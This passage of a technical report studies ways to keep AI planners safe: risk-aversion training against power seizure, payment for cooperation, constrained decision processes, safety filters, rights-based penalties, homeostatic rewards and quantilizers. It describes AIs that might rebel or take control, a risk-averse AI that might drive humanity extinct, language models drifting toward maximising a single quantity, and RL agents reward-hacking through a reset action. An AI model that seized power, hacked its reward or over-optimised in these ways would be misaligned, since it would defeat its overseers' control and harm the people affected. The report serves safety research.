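Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to seize power, so the proposal depends on the AI learning caution from small gambles and applying it to enormous ones. Forethought reports that in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026), risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomical stakes. Thornley was also an author of that study.

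He also worked with Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) on *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They gave four open models a written description of a risk-averse character and trained them to behave as if the description were always in their instructions. In one test question, the model has $70,000 and can take either an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000. It loses everything if the gamble fails. The gamble for the smaller prize is the answer that fits the curve, though its average gain is about $14,000, compared with $679,000 for the other.

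The two Gemma models learned the character almost as well as if it had been in their instructions, while the two Qwen models improved much less on average. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best-trained version of each Qwen model chose correctly 90 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained on the original format. On Gemma, those simpler methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which is unwelcome because patience matters in managing a shared resource.

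These tests used hypothetical choices and models of up to 31 billion parameters. They show that training can change what a model says it would choose, but they are weaker evidence of what a far more capable system would do if it had a real chance to take control.

### Objections to paying for cooperation

Forethought accepts that payment won't restrain an AI that is nearly certain a rebellion would succeed. The AI has to think payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, and the proposal is meant for systems at an earlier stage. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether this would remove useful warnings, since the only AIs to rebel would be those that nobody could stop. The reply was that an AI that revealed its wrong goals in exchange for payment would serve as a warning without the damage of a rebellion. That works only if such AIs come forward, because an AI that accepted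 payment without revealing its goals would give no warning.

Other people could also try to buy the AI's services. Forethought answers that a risk-averse AI cares more about an offer's credibility than its size. It would choose a 51 per cent chance of $394 from its developer over a 50 per cent chance of the universe from a stranger. This assumes that the AI trusts its developer more than outsiders, and the developer could lose that trust by making false offers in tests.

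The most important objection for a welfare planner concerns losses. The curve has an upper limit but no lower one, and it falls steeply below zero. At a total of −2,000 the value is about −485 million, so even a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome lowers the expected value by 4.85, while no gain from zero can add more than 1. Forethought illustrates the point with an AI that cares about paperclips. An AI that applied this curve to human welfare and cared about nothing else might refuse instructions that would almost certainly do great good. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a small risk of something worse. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation, so designers who want to cap a population's total can't simply reuse the curve.

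### Whose attitude to risk should an agent follow?

An AI that acts for people also needs an attitude to the risks it takes with their money, health or time. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, funded by an OpenAI grant, distinguishes proxy agents, which take on their user's attitude, from off-the-shelf tools, which come with an attitude the developer has chosen. In either case, a reckless agent can expose its developers to legal and moral responsibility for what it does.

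A proxy has to learn its user's attitude to risk. Rethink Priorities considers learning it by imitation, from instructions or from a model of the user's preferences, and warns that some ways of measuring people's attitudes are much more reliable than others. Current models may also struggle to apply what they learn. Liu, Tang and colleagues found in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* that language models made reasonable choices for people with different attitudes in simple settings but did worse in complex ones. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that lets users adjust how cautious it is about rare, severely harmful replies without retraining it.

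A separate setting for each user works well when each user bears the consequences alone. If 600 people want the gamble and 400 don't, separate coins let every agent do as its user wishes. If everyone shares one coin, some users' attitude has to override that of others. Separate agents can also create a shared risk that none of their users chose. Suppose 1,000 agents follow their users faithfully but all rely on the same forecast, which has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The risk to each user is modest, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 lose together.

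## Constraints that keep a population inside a safe region

A planner that maximises the square root of the total requires a larger gain before it accepts a shared risk, but a large enough gain can still lead it to accept the risk. Designers can instead restrict which policies the planner may choose from, and let it maximise the plain total among those. The restriction has to keep working when the population grows and when the effects of a policy are uncertain.

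### Why a fixed penalty fails in a large population

Suppose the designers of the invented fishery subtract 600 units from the planner's total in the season when the stock collapses. With 1,000 households, intensive fishing then brings 1,000 units a season minus an expected penalty of 60. If V is its discounted value,

V = 1,000 − 60 + 0.81V, which gives V = 940 / 0.19 = 4,947.

Cautious fishing is worth 5,000, so the penalty deters the planner. The same penalty no longer deters the planner if more households share the fishery and each still catches as much as before.

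| Households | Intensive fishing with the penalty | Cautious fishing | The maximiser's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,947 | 5,000 | Cautious |
| 1,200 | 6,000 | 6,000 | Either |
| 2,000 | 10,211 | 10,000 | Intensive |
| 1,000,000 | 5,262,842 | 5,000,000 | Intensive |

The gain from intensive fishing grows with the population, so the break-even penalty does too, at 0.5 units per household. A fixed penalty would be too small for a large enough population. A penalty of 0.6 units per household would be enough for a population of any size, but only at the current catch. If better nets raised the intensive catch from 1 unit to 1.1, the break-even penalty would triple to 1.5 units per household. The designers would have to foresee every such increase in the catch.

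An enormous penalty can make the planner too cautious instead. Suppose cautious fishing also carries a one in 10,000 risk of collapse each season. A penalty above 5,000 units per household would then make the planner close the fishery permanently and let everyone go hungry.

### Limits on expected harm, on its probability and on every state

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions to an ordinary decision problem, with a limit on each. The planner maximises its total among the policies that respect the limits. The outcomes this prevents depend on how the designers state each limit.

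Suppose each of three plans would ruin 100 of the 1,000 households on average, where a ruined household loses its fishing for good.

| Plan | At most 100 ruined on average | At most a 5% chance that more than 150 are ruined | Never more than 150 ruined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut out 100 chosen households | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Separate 10% risk for each household | Passes | Passes | Fails |
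| One 10% risk shared by everyone | Passes | Fails | Fails |

A limit on expected harm treats the three plans alike. A limit on probability rules out the shared disaster but allows the separate risks, which have less than a one-in-a-million chance of ruining more than 150 households. The limit on every state rules out the separate risks too, because of that small chance. But it allows the plan that is certain to ruin 100 people's livelihoods, because it depends only on the number of victims and not on whether anyone chose them. Designers who object to that plan need a further constraint on how the planner treats individuals.

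The effect of a limit depends on the period it covers as well as its wording. If the chance that the stock ever collapses may not exceed 10 per cent, the planner can fish intensively for only one season, because a second would raise the chance to 19 per cent. It does so immediately, since discounting makes earlier gains worth more, and its expected catch per household rises from 5 units to 5.05. It must then fish cautiously forever, so it has to keep a record of having used its intensive season. A planner that recalculated every year with a fresh 10 per cent limit would fish intensively every year.

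Many constrained problems limit a discounted cost. *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning* (Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues, 2024) contrasts its method with earlier work by Mondal and colleagues, who set a threshold on a discounted sum of costs for a large group of agents. In the fishery, a later collapse would count for less under such a limit. With a limit of 0.1 on the discounted chance of collapse, the planner could fish intensively with a probability of 11 per cent in every season, forever. This gives each household 5.05 units, the same as the single intensive season, so the planner has no reason to prefer the single season. But the stock would have an even chance of collapsing within about 63 seasons, and would be certain to collapse eventually.

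### States from which safety is still possible

A limit on every state raises another problem, because a system can be inside the safe region but already bound to leave it. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics that Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, deals with this by finding the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which at least one policy keeps the system inside the safe region forever.

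In a different fishery, the fish left after each season's catch multiply by 1.2, up to a maximum stock of 1,000 tonnes. The designers call a state safe if the stock is at least 200 tonnes, and they also require a catch of at least 50 tonnes a season so that people can eat. If the stock is 300 tonnes, a catch of 50 leaves 250, which grow back to 300. If the stock is 290 tonnes, the same catch leaves 240, which grow back only to 288. The shortfall from 300 tonnes grows by 20 per cent every season, and after 13 seasons the stock falls below 200 tonnes.

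The kernel therefore starts at 300 tonnes. If a planner checked only whether the stock was above 200 tonnes, it would detect no problem for 12 seasons, and by then no permitted catch could save the stock. A planner that uses the kernel allows only catches that leave next season's stock at 300 tonnes or more. From a stock of 400 tonnes, it can take up to 150. Any policy that follows this rule is safe, whatever total it maximises.

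Uncertainty shrinks the kernel. If the fish might multiply by only 1.1 in a bad year, the planner needs a stock of 550 tonnes to stay safe through any run of bad years. If the stock might not grow at all in some years, the kernel is empty, because a long enough run of such years would exhaust a stock of any size. The designers then have to lower the required catch or accept some probability of failure.

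Calculating a kernel is practical for one fish stock but much harder for a society. A grid with 100 values for each of six quantities has a trillion states, and describing every person in a population would require far more.

### Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model of a government

Berdoz and Wattenhofer judge each state by the welfare still possible from it, which avoids having to list states. In the slides for their paper, they say that governments should, in theory, predict how each course of action would change society and select the one that maximises social welfare.

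The social Markov decision process models a society whose members have delegated some decisions to an AI. A state describes every person and their environment, and the actions are the delegated decisions. After each action, the society moves to a new state in which everyone has a utility between Umin and Umax. The reward is the expected value of a power mean of those utilities. The population and its preferences stay fixed.

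They call a policy probably approximately aligned if, with a high enough probability, its expected discounted welfare is within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. Such a policy exists if the AI's model of the world is accurate enough. They measure accuracy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and grows as they diverge. For every state and action, it has to be less than

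ε² × (1 − g)^6 / (8 × (Umax − Umin)²),

where ε is the tolerance and g the discount factor. If g is 0.9 and the tolerance is 1 per cent of the range of possible welfare, the limit is about 1.25 × 10^−9.

A model of the invented fishery would have to estimate the 10 per cent risk of collapse to within about 0.0015 percentage points to meet that limit, which would take records of some 400 million seasons. Even with a perfect model, the paper's planning method would have to look at least 86 seasons ahead and sample more than 10 trillion possible next states for each action it considered. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call the method computable because this effort doesn't depend on the number of states.

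The accuracy condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the fishery, a planner would choose the policy with the highest total as long as it estimated the risk of collapse at less than 11.1 per cent. The theorem requires much greater accuracy because it has to cover every possible society, including those where the best two policies are almost equally good. Berdoz and Wattenhofer think such a policy is unlikely to serve as a main tool for social decisions.

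### A filter for any policy

One proposal is a weaker guarantee that works with any existing policy, such as one built on a language model. The designers choose a floor for future welfare. An action counts as safe if following the best policy from the next season on would still meet that floor, on average over the states the action might lead to. A filter removes unsafe actions from the policy's options.

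Their Theorem 8 explains how to build the filter. The value of an action is this season's welfare plus g times the best possible welfare from next season on. An action is therefore safe if

value ≥ g × floor + this season's welfare.

The filter has only an estimate of the value, and it doesn't know this season's welfare exactly either. It replaces this season's welfare with Umax, the most it could be, and adds a margin for error:

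estimated value ≥ g × floor + Umax + margin.

The margin allows for inaccuracy in the model, the limited number of people asked and futures sampled, and welfare after the last season the planner evaluates. Any action that passes is safe with at least the probability the designers chose.

The invented fishery shows a drawback of replacing this season's welfare with Umax. Suppose welfare is the average catch, with Umax = 1, and the model is perfect, so the margin is zero.

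| Action | This season | Best future from next season | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious fishing | 0.5 | 5.26 | 5.24 |
| Intensive fishing | 1.0 | 4.74 | 5.26 |

With a floor of 5, cautious fishing is safe by the definition and intensive fishing is not. But the filter requires a value of 0.9 × 5 + 1 = 5.5, so it blocks both. With a floor of 4, it requires 4.6 and allows both. With a floor of 4.72, it requires 5.248, so it allows intensive fishing and blocks cautious fishing.

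No value of the floor makes the filter allow only cautious fishing. The filter applies the same threshold to every action in a given state, so as the floor rises, the action with the highest estimated total is the last to be blocked. If that action risks collapse, the filter can block it only by blocking every action. Theorem 8 still holds, because every action the filter allows meets the floor.

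Designers could fix this by replacing Umax with an estimate of each action's own welfare this season. With a floor of 5, cautious fishing would then need a value of 5 and would pass, while intensive fishing would need 5.5 and would fail. The proof holds for this version if the margin also covers the error in the extra estimate.

### A misprint in Equation 10

After blocking some actions, the filter has to rescale the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. If the permitted actions had a combined probability of Π, the filter should divide each one's probability by Π, but Equation 10 in the paper divides by 1 − Π.

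Suppose a policy fishes intensively with probability 0.75 and cautiously with probability 0.25, and the filter blocks intensive fishing. Cautious fishing should then have a probability of 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. The printed formula gives 0.25 / 0.75, or one third, and leaves the other two thirds unassigned. If the filter blocked cautious fishing instead, the formula would give intensive fishing a probability of 3.

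This is almost certainly a misprint. It doesn't affect Theorem 8, whose proof depends only on which actions the filter permits and not on how often the policy chooses them.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The definition of a safe action averages over the states that might follow. In the fishery with a floor of 4.5, intensive fishing counts as safe because a 90 per cent chance that the stock survives offsets a 10 per cent chance that it collapses. The probability that designers choose in Theorem 8 limits how often the filter misjudges an action, not how often the stock collapses.

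The definition also concerns the welfare that is still possible, which may differ from the welfare people get. A policy that closed the fishery forever would leave the households with no fish, but it would be safe by this definition at any floor up to 5.26, because a better policy could always reopen the fishery next season.

The floor applies to the aggregate, so a minority can fall below it, and using Nash welfare instead of the average only partly prevents this. Suppose 900 households get 0.6 units every season and 100 get 0.01. Over time, the average meets a floor of 5, but Nash welfare is only 3.98 and fails. If just one household gets 0.01 and the other 999 get 0.6, Nash welfare is 5.98 and the arrangement passes. Only using the lowest score as the aggregate would protect that household, and Theorem 8 doesn't cover that case.

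A chance of error in each decision is a smaller problem. If a system makes one decision a day for ten years, the designers can keep the total chance of a misjudgement below 1 per cent by setting the chance for each decision to about 2.7 in a million. This hardly affects the margin, because the margin depends on that chance only through the square root of a logarithm. For a planner that looks 50 steps ahead, compares two actions and samples a billion futures for each, the part of the margin that covers sampling grows by less than half a per cent.

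Errors in the model have a far larger effect. With a discount factor of 0.9, a KL divergence above about 0.004 between the model and the true dynamics makes the margin so large that the filter blocks every action, even at the lowest possible floor. If the true risk of collapse were 10 per cent, a model that put it at 7 or 13 per cent would be too inaccurate. The designers also have to know how inaccurate their model is. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that measuring this exactly requires knowing the true dynamics, and suggest using a conservative estimate.

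When the filter blocks every action, the system stops. Berdoz and Wattenhofer argue that society is then probably not in a destructive state, because the previous action passed the test. But the test averages over outcomes, so an action can pass and still leave society in a destructive state. After a season of intensive fishing that passed, for example, there is still a 10 per cent chance that the stock is gone. A government that stops deciding also leaves the old rules in force, good or bad.

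### Constraints on a whole distribution

Safe-M3-UCRL, an algorithm by Jusup and colleagues, constrains the population as a whole. It controls a very large number of identical, cooperating agents, such as the vehicles of a ride-hailing company. It treats the fleet as infinitely large, describes it by the share of vehicles in each place instead of tracking each vehicle, and trains one policy that every vehicle follows. The designers choose a function that scores how safe any distribution is, and the score must stay above a threshold at every step.

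The algorithm doesn't know in advance how its actions will move the fleet. It learns this from repeated episodes, such as days of service, and keeps track of how uncertain its model is. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It calculates how far the true distribution could be from the one it predicts at each step.
2. It raises the safety threshold by enough to cover that difference, so a plan that is safe on paper should also be safe in reality.
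3. Among the dynamics that fit the data, it assumes the ones that would allow the highest reward, and looks for the best policy that meets the raised threshold.
4. It runs the policy, collects new data and updates the model.

The algorithm therefore uses optimistic estimates of reward, which leads it to explore, and pessimistic estimates of safety. The extra margin shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

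To enforce the threshold, the algorithm adds a log barrier to the reward at each step. This is a weighted logarithm of the slack, the amount by which the distribution exceeds the raised threshold. With a weight of 1, a slack of 0.1 subtracts 2.3 from the reward, a slack of 0.01 subtracts 4.6, and the amount subtracted grows without limit as the slack approaches zero. No finite reward can therefore outweigh crossing the threshold, whereas a large enough reward could outweigh the 600-unit penalty in the fishery. However, the barrier also affects policies that are well within the limit, because they can always raise their score by moving further from it.

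One benchmark compares a constraint with a penalty, using simulated agents that move around a ring and seek the most rewarding places. An earlier algorithm discouraged crowding by subtracting a penalty from the reward, and its agents spread out about as much as under a mild constraint. When Jusup and colleagues required the agents to be much more evenly spread, their algorithm met the requirement at every step, while the solutions with the penalty did not. Designers could have increased the penalty, but they would have needed trial and error to find the right size.

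The guarantee requires the fleet to start in a safe distribution, small changes to have limited effects, and the model's estimates of its own uncertainty to be reliable. The experiments use a group of neural networks as the model. Jusup and colleagues note that such a group doesn't guarantee reliable estimates, although they found no need to correct the estimates. The margin given by the formula can also become very large over many steps. If vehicles that start apart stay at least as far apart under the same action, the formula multiplies errors by at least three at each step, and so by at least 177,000 by the twelfth step.

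### Vehicles in Shenzhen

Jusup and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation based on five weeks of vehicle journeys in central Shenzhen in 2016. The policy repositions empty vehicles every 15 minutes between 7 and 10 pm. Its reward rises as the distribution of vehicles more closely matches the demand for rides. Without a constraint, the policy sends vehicles to the busy centre and underserves residential areas in the northwest and northeast.

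The constraint sets a minimum for entropy, which measures how evenly the vehicles are spread. The simulation divides the area into 625 squares, so each level of entropy corresponds to an even spread over some number of squares.

| Distribution | Share of maximum entropy | Equivalent even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for rides | 0.67 | 75 squares |
| Minimum required | 0.85 | 238 squares |
| Learned policy, infinite fleet | 0.96 | 483 squares |
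| Learned policy, 10,000 vehicles | 0.92 | 373 squares |

The learned policy met the constraint throughout the evening. It took about 80 simulated days to match a policy trained on the true dynamics when one vehicle collected data, and about 15 days when ten did. The city's real fleet had around 17,000 vehicles in 2016, so the test with 10,000 is fairly realistic in size.

The policy spread the vehicles far more evenly than the constraint required. In another test, a policy trained with a threshold of 0.50 never fell below 0.85, even though matching demand perfectly would have given 0.67. A likely reason is that the barrier rewards extra slack. Setting the threshold therefore gave the designers little control over how much service the busy areas lost.

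The constraint doesn't guarantee service to any particular neighbourhood either. A fleet spread evenly over 238 squares would meet it while leaving the other 387 empty. The policy also sent some vehicles into water and to places without roads. Jusup and colleagues say that their method guarantees safety for the system as a whole, not for individuals, and that treating each agent separately becomes intractable in a large population. They suggest giving some areas more weight in the constraint and unsuitable areas no weight. Weighting helps when designers know which areas matter, just as a guardrail for each group of users helps a company that has chosen the groups well.

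### Rights that a reward cannot outbid

Human rights offer a way to protect individuals without calculations about the whole population. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes that AI systems should pursue their goals only within limits set by negative rights, which protect people from interference. These include the rights to life, to property and not to be tortured. The proposal leaves positive rights, which entitle people to receive something such as education, mainly to the state.

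They define a violation by what a particular court or similar body would decide. An AI system would learn to predict those decisions from past cases, laws and human feedback, and would check its plans before acting. In a small trial, they gave the language model GPT-3 a description of a recommender system that planned to get more clicks by steering users towards conspiracy videos. GPT-3 judged that the plan violated freedom of thought. They stress that this ability was not robust, and they frame the technical problem without claiming to solve it.

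Almost every action carries some tiny risk to somebody, so a ban on all risk would prevent the system from doing almost anything. Bajgar and Horenovsky propose blocking plans whose risk exceeds a very low threshold and penalising the remaining plans in proportion to their risk. For comparison, they calculate that Americans tolerate about 1.3 deaths a year for every 10,000 road vehicles.

The paper also gives a formula for a penalty meant to outweigh any reward from the system's task. If Rmax is the most reward the system could get from its task, the penalty for a violation should be Rmax / p. The paper describes p as the minimum probability with which the system should respect the right, but the formula can't work if p means that. With p = 0.99, the penalty would be barely larger than Rmax, and a plan with a 50 per cent risk of a violation could still be worthwhile.

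The formula works if p is instead the smallest risk of violation that the designers want to deter. In the fishery, Rmax is 10,000 units. To deter every plan with at least a 1 per cent risk of violating a right, the penalty must be at least 1 million units. A plan with exactly that risk then has an expected penalty of 10,000 units, which equals the most the planner could gain. If the population doubles, Rmax and the required penalty also double.

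This penalty avoids the failure of the 600-unit penalty because the designers derive it from the largest possible gain. It therefore requires a task reward with an upper limit. Bajgar and Horenovsky warn that without one, an exceptional opportunity could outweigh the penalty. A planner that could open new villages without limit would have no Rmax, so only an outright block would work. Whatever the size of the penalty, the system could also still accept a risk below p, such as 0.5 per cent, for a large enough gain.

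A threshold for each person's risk doesn't distinguish separate risks from shared ones. If a system may expose each of a million people to a one-in-10,000 risk of death, it may cause about 100 separate deaths or take a one-in-10,000 chance of killing all million together. Designers who care about the difference need an additional limit on shared losses.

Bajgar and Horenovsky explain that courts can restrict most rights when they conflict with other rights or with the public interest, and that the right not to suffer torture is a rare absolute one. In their proposal, the law defines exceptions in advance or a legitimate public authority decides on them. The planner is not allowed to make exceptions to raise its own total.

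Negative rights would stop the planner from seizing a household's boat, but they might not stop it from allocating a household no fish, unless a court held that the household already had a right to a share. A guarantee of 0.3 units a season for everyone would have to be a separate constraint, and the planner could honour it only while enough fish remained.

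## Systems that stop short of the maximum

A planner that maximises a total within constraints still raises it as far as the constraints allow, so it exploits anything the designers failed to forbid. Designers can also limit how hard the planner maximises. The simplest way is to give it a target for each person and count exceeding the target as a failure, as well as falling short.

### Targets in place of totals

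Living bodies regulate their temperature and blood sugar in this way, which biologists call homeostasis. A homeostatic score for a season in the fishery could be

−[(u1 − t)² + (u2 − t)² + ... + (uN − t)²],

where t is the target catch per household. The score can't rise above 0, and it reaches 0 only when every household gets exactly t.

The target has to apply to each household separately. If the designers set a total target of 600 units, the planner could hit it by giving 600 households 1 unit each and the other 400 nothing. With a target of 0.6 units per household, that plan scores −240 and an equal division scores 0.

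This score also makes the planner of the invented fishery cautious, because squaring makes a shortfall of 1 unit count four times as much as a shortfall of 0.5. Suppose the target is 1 unit, which only intensive fishing can provide. Cautious fishing falls short by 0.5 units every season, for a discounted score of −2.5 per household. Intensive fishing hits the target until the stock collapses, but then scores −1 every season, for a discounted score of −4.74.

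The protection disappears if the target is far out of reach. With a target of 6 units, cautious fishing scores −302.5 and intensive fishing −302.1, so the planner risks the stock again. The planner switches to intensive fishing at a target of about 5.25 units. Beyond that, every possible catch is so far below the target that the planner behaves almost as if it were maximising the total.

### Balancing several goals

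Roland Pihlakas makes the broadest case for rewards of this kind in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (2024). Pihlakas argues that too much of a good thing, such as food or water, usually harms the need it was meant to serve. A goal with an upper limit also gives the system less reason to take extreme actions, and nobody can become a utility monster if giving them too much lowers the score.

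Some goals, such as earning money, have no natural limit. For these, Pihlakas recommends applying diminishing returns to each goal before adding the scores together. Suppose an agent can collect ten coins in any mixture of gold and silver. A plain sum gives every mixture a score of 10. If the score is instead the sum of the square roots of the two counts, five of each scores about 4.5 and ten of one kind scores about 3.2, so the agent collects both.

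He compares safety goals to the constraints in an optimisation problem, but would treat many of them as soft. The agent could give up a little safety, but would incur a penalty that rises exponentially as it moves further from the target. In this report's terms, that is still a penalty rather than a hard constraint, but it is much harder to outweigh than a fixed penalty, particularly when the gains from giving up safety have diminishing returns.

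Pihlakas built eight main benchmarks to test whether agents can learn such goals. Each is a small grid world where an agent looks for resources such as food, water, gold and silver. In one, food regrows more slowly as it becomes scarce, and not at all once it is gone. In another, the agent loses points for eating too little or too much. In a third, it must balance food and drink, because eating doesn't make up for thirst. In benchmarks with two agents, an agent earns a cooperation score for letting the other reach the resources. The agents train and are tested on different sets of random maps, so memorising a map doesn't help.

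He also says that agents should not be able to game these benchmarks, because the score combines several goals with diminishing returns. That is plausible as long as an agent can't change the quantities that the score measures.

### Language models that lose the balance

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, turned similar problems into text, without a map, and gave them to two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each of the four tasks had ten trials of 100 steps. At every step the model read the current amounts and the reward for its last action, then chose what to do next. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, summarise what happened:

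| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Harvest a resource that regrows | One model let it build up fully and then harvested too little; the other harvested enough to slow its growth, but didn't exhaust it |
| Keep one quantity near a target | Both models largely succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both models pushed one quantity far too high, and sometimes neglected one |
| Divide a limited harvest between two goals with diminishing returns | Both models often pursued one goal and ignored the other |

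The failures usually began after a period of good play, when the models' context windows were still far from full. Once a model had started to fail, it seldom recovered. In some trials the models played well to the end. An explicit hint to balance the two goals helped considerably in the last task, though not every time.

*BioBlue* illustrates the failures with excerpts from individual runs and gives no total scores, so it is better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they do. It also tested only two models, both small and from 2024.

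The abstract by Pihlakas and colleagues describes models whose effective objective drifts towards maximising a single quantity. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation they suggest, that a model may increasingly copy its own recent actions instead of responding to the situation. Copying would explain the repetitive swings in both the harvesting and the balancing tasks. In one of the target tasks, a model took more at each step than at the last, which looks more like maximising but could also come from continuing a pattern of rising numbers. Another possible cause they suggest is that developers train models on rewards summed without diminishing returns. They tested neither explanation. The problem for a designer is much the same in each case, because stating a correct homeostatic reward at every step did not keep the models on target.

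### A capped reward that agents collected without doing the task

A limit on reward should make cheating less attractive, because there is little to gain from it. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with agents that learned by trial and reward in a small grid world. Each agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

Besides a reward for reaching the goal, the agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need was a number between 0 (satisfied) and 1, started at 0.5 and grew over time. Write D for the sum of their squares, which starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step the agent received a reward equal to the fall in D. Over T steps these rewards add up to

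(D0 − D1) + (D1 − D2) + ... = D0 − DT.

D can't be negative, so the total can't exceed 0.75, whatever the agent does. Metoyer proves that discounting doesn't raise this cap.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents with this action learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. In a second task, where the agent had to fetch a ball from behind a locked door, agents succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

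A perfect optimiser of this reward would have used the reset and still solved the task. An agent that pressed the reset on its first step and then went to the goal would earn nearly 0.75 for the reset and nearly 1 for the goal, while an agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the first task, and on each one the best route with one or two presses earned at least 1.46.

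The trained agents never got that far and kept choosing almost at random among the seven available actions. They picked up the key in most episodes but seldom opened the door. When Metoyer replayed them, they collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum reward available from the needs.

Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the reset about 91 times in 640 steps, which probably keeps its needs low and earns nearly the whole 0.75 before it has learned anything. After that, the agent mostly learns from its needs when to press. The learning algorithm also rescaled its feedback in most of these settings, so the frequent small rewards may have obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training records fit this account. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal by chance, but of the 77 that did so and later failed, only 7 had partly learned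 to reach it before failing.

Charging the agent for each press restored the task. The sweep covered one setting, with 20 runs at each cost:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 |
| No reset available | 20 |

This surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that about 3 runs would succeed with a penalty of 0.1. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops using the reset when the penalty for using it exceeds about 0.011. At 0.01, pressing once and then going to the goal is still worthwhile, but the learner kept pressing and usually failed.

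These results count against the idea that a bounded reward is safe because cheating gains little. They are weaker evidence against homeostatic goals in general. Without the reset, agents with the same needs succeeded in all 20 runs, compared with 11 of 20 for agents rewarded only for reaching the goal. Metoyer's reward does not penalise excess, so the experiments test a cap rather than a two-sided target. The experiments also involve single agents, two small worlds and one learning algorithm.

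None of the experiments added up scores over a population. If one press could reset a record of hunger for 1,000 households, and each household's reward worked like this agent's, the press could add up to 750 to the total reward. A penalty of 0.1 would then be too small to matter, so the designers would probably have to raise it as the number of people grew, as they would the penalty for collapse in the fishery.

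### Choosing at random among the best

A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2015, limits optimisation without capping the score. Designers start with a distribution of policies they trust, such as the fishing plans experienced managers tend to choose. The system ranks these policies by estimated total and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities from the original distribution. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best-scoring tenth.

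*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares stopping short of the maximum to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected the apples. A system that searched the heap for the highest score might choose among only bad ones.

The guarantee has a short proof. Let P(a) be the trusted probability of policy a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. A policy outside the top fraction has Q(a) = 0. A policy inside it has Q(a) = P(a)/q. If several policies tie at the boundary, they share what is left in proportion to P, as in the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and each gets at most P(a)/q. So for every policy,

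Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the expected harm from policy a, which can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all policies gives

expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under P)/q.

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if designers don't know which policies are harmful or how to measure harm. Designers can also let c(a) be the probability that more than 150 households lose their fishing at once, so that the bound covers a shared disaster as well as an average loss.

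Suppose the managers are equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, one of which would destroy the stock. The estimated catches follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 units per household and a standard deviation of 0.1.

| How the system chooses | Average estimated catch | Highest possible chance of the destructive plan |
|---|---|---|
| As the managers do | 0.50 | 0.01% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.1% |
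| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.77 | 1% |
| Maximiser | 0.89 | 100% |

The last column assumes the worst case, in which the destructive plan has the highest estimate. This can easily happen when the plan's estimate is high because of an error, as in the cases behind Goodhart's law. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 improves on the managers by about two thirds as much as the maximiser does, with a hundredth of the maximiser's worst-case risk.

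All of this depends on the trusted distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such distributions would come from. Records of human decisions are an obvious source, but human managers presided over the collapse of the Newfoundland cod. If the managers' plans destroyed the stock 2 per cent of the time, the bound for q = 0.01 would be 200 per cent, which would not rule out any level of risk. The records may also contain little information about situations that no manager has faced. Choosing q is also a problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which applies quantilizing to agents whose reward signal may be wrong, leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

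### What repeated decisions do to the bound

The factor 1/q applies to each decision, so a small risk each season can still add up to a large one over many seasons. The problem is much worse when harm builds up through a series of choices. Suppose one season of heavy fishing does no lasting damage, but ten in a row destroy the stock. The managers fish heavily one season in ten, independently of what they did before, so the chance that they fish heavily in all of any given ten seasons is one in 10 billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses afresh every season and estimates a higher catch from heavy fishing. Heavy fishing makes up exactly the top tenth of its options, so it fishes heavily every season and is certain to destroy the stock. The bound is still correct, but over ten decisions the factor is 10^10.

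Designers can avoid this by having the system choose a policy for all ten seasons at once. The factor is then 10 for the whole period, and the chance of ten heavy seasons is at most one in a billion. The system also catches much less, since the best tenth of the managers' ten-season records contain just under three heavy seasons on average. The policy can respond to new surveys, but the system must keep the policy it has drawn, because the factors multiply again if it draws a new one each year.

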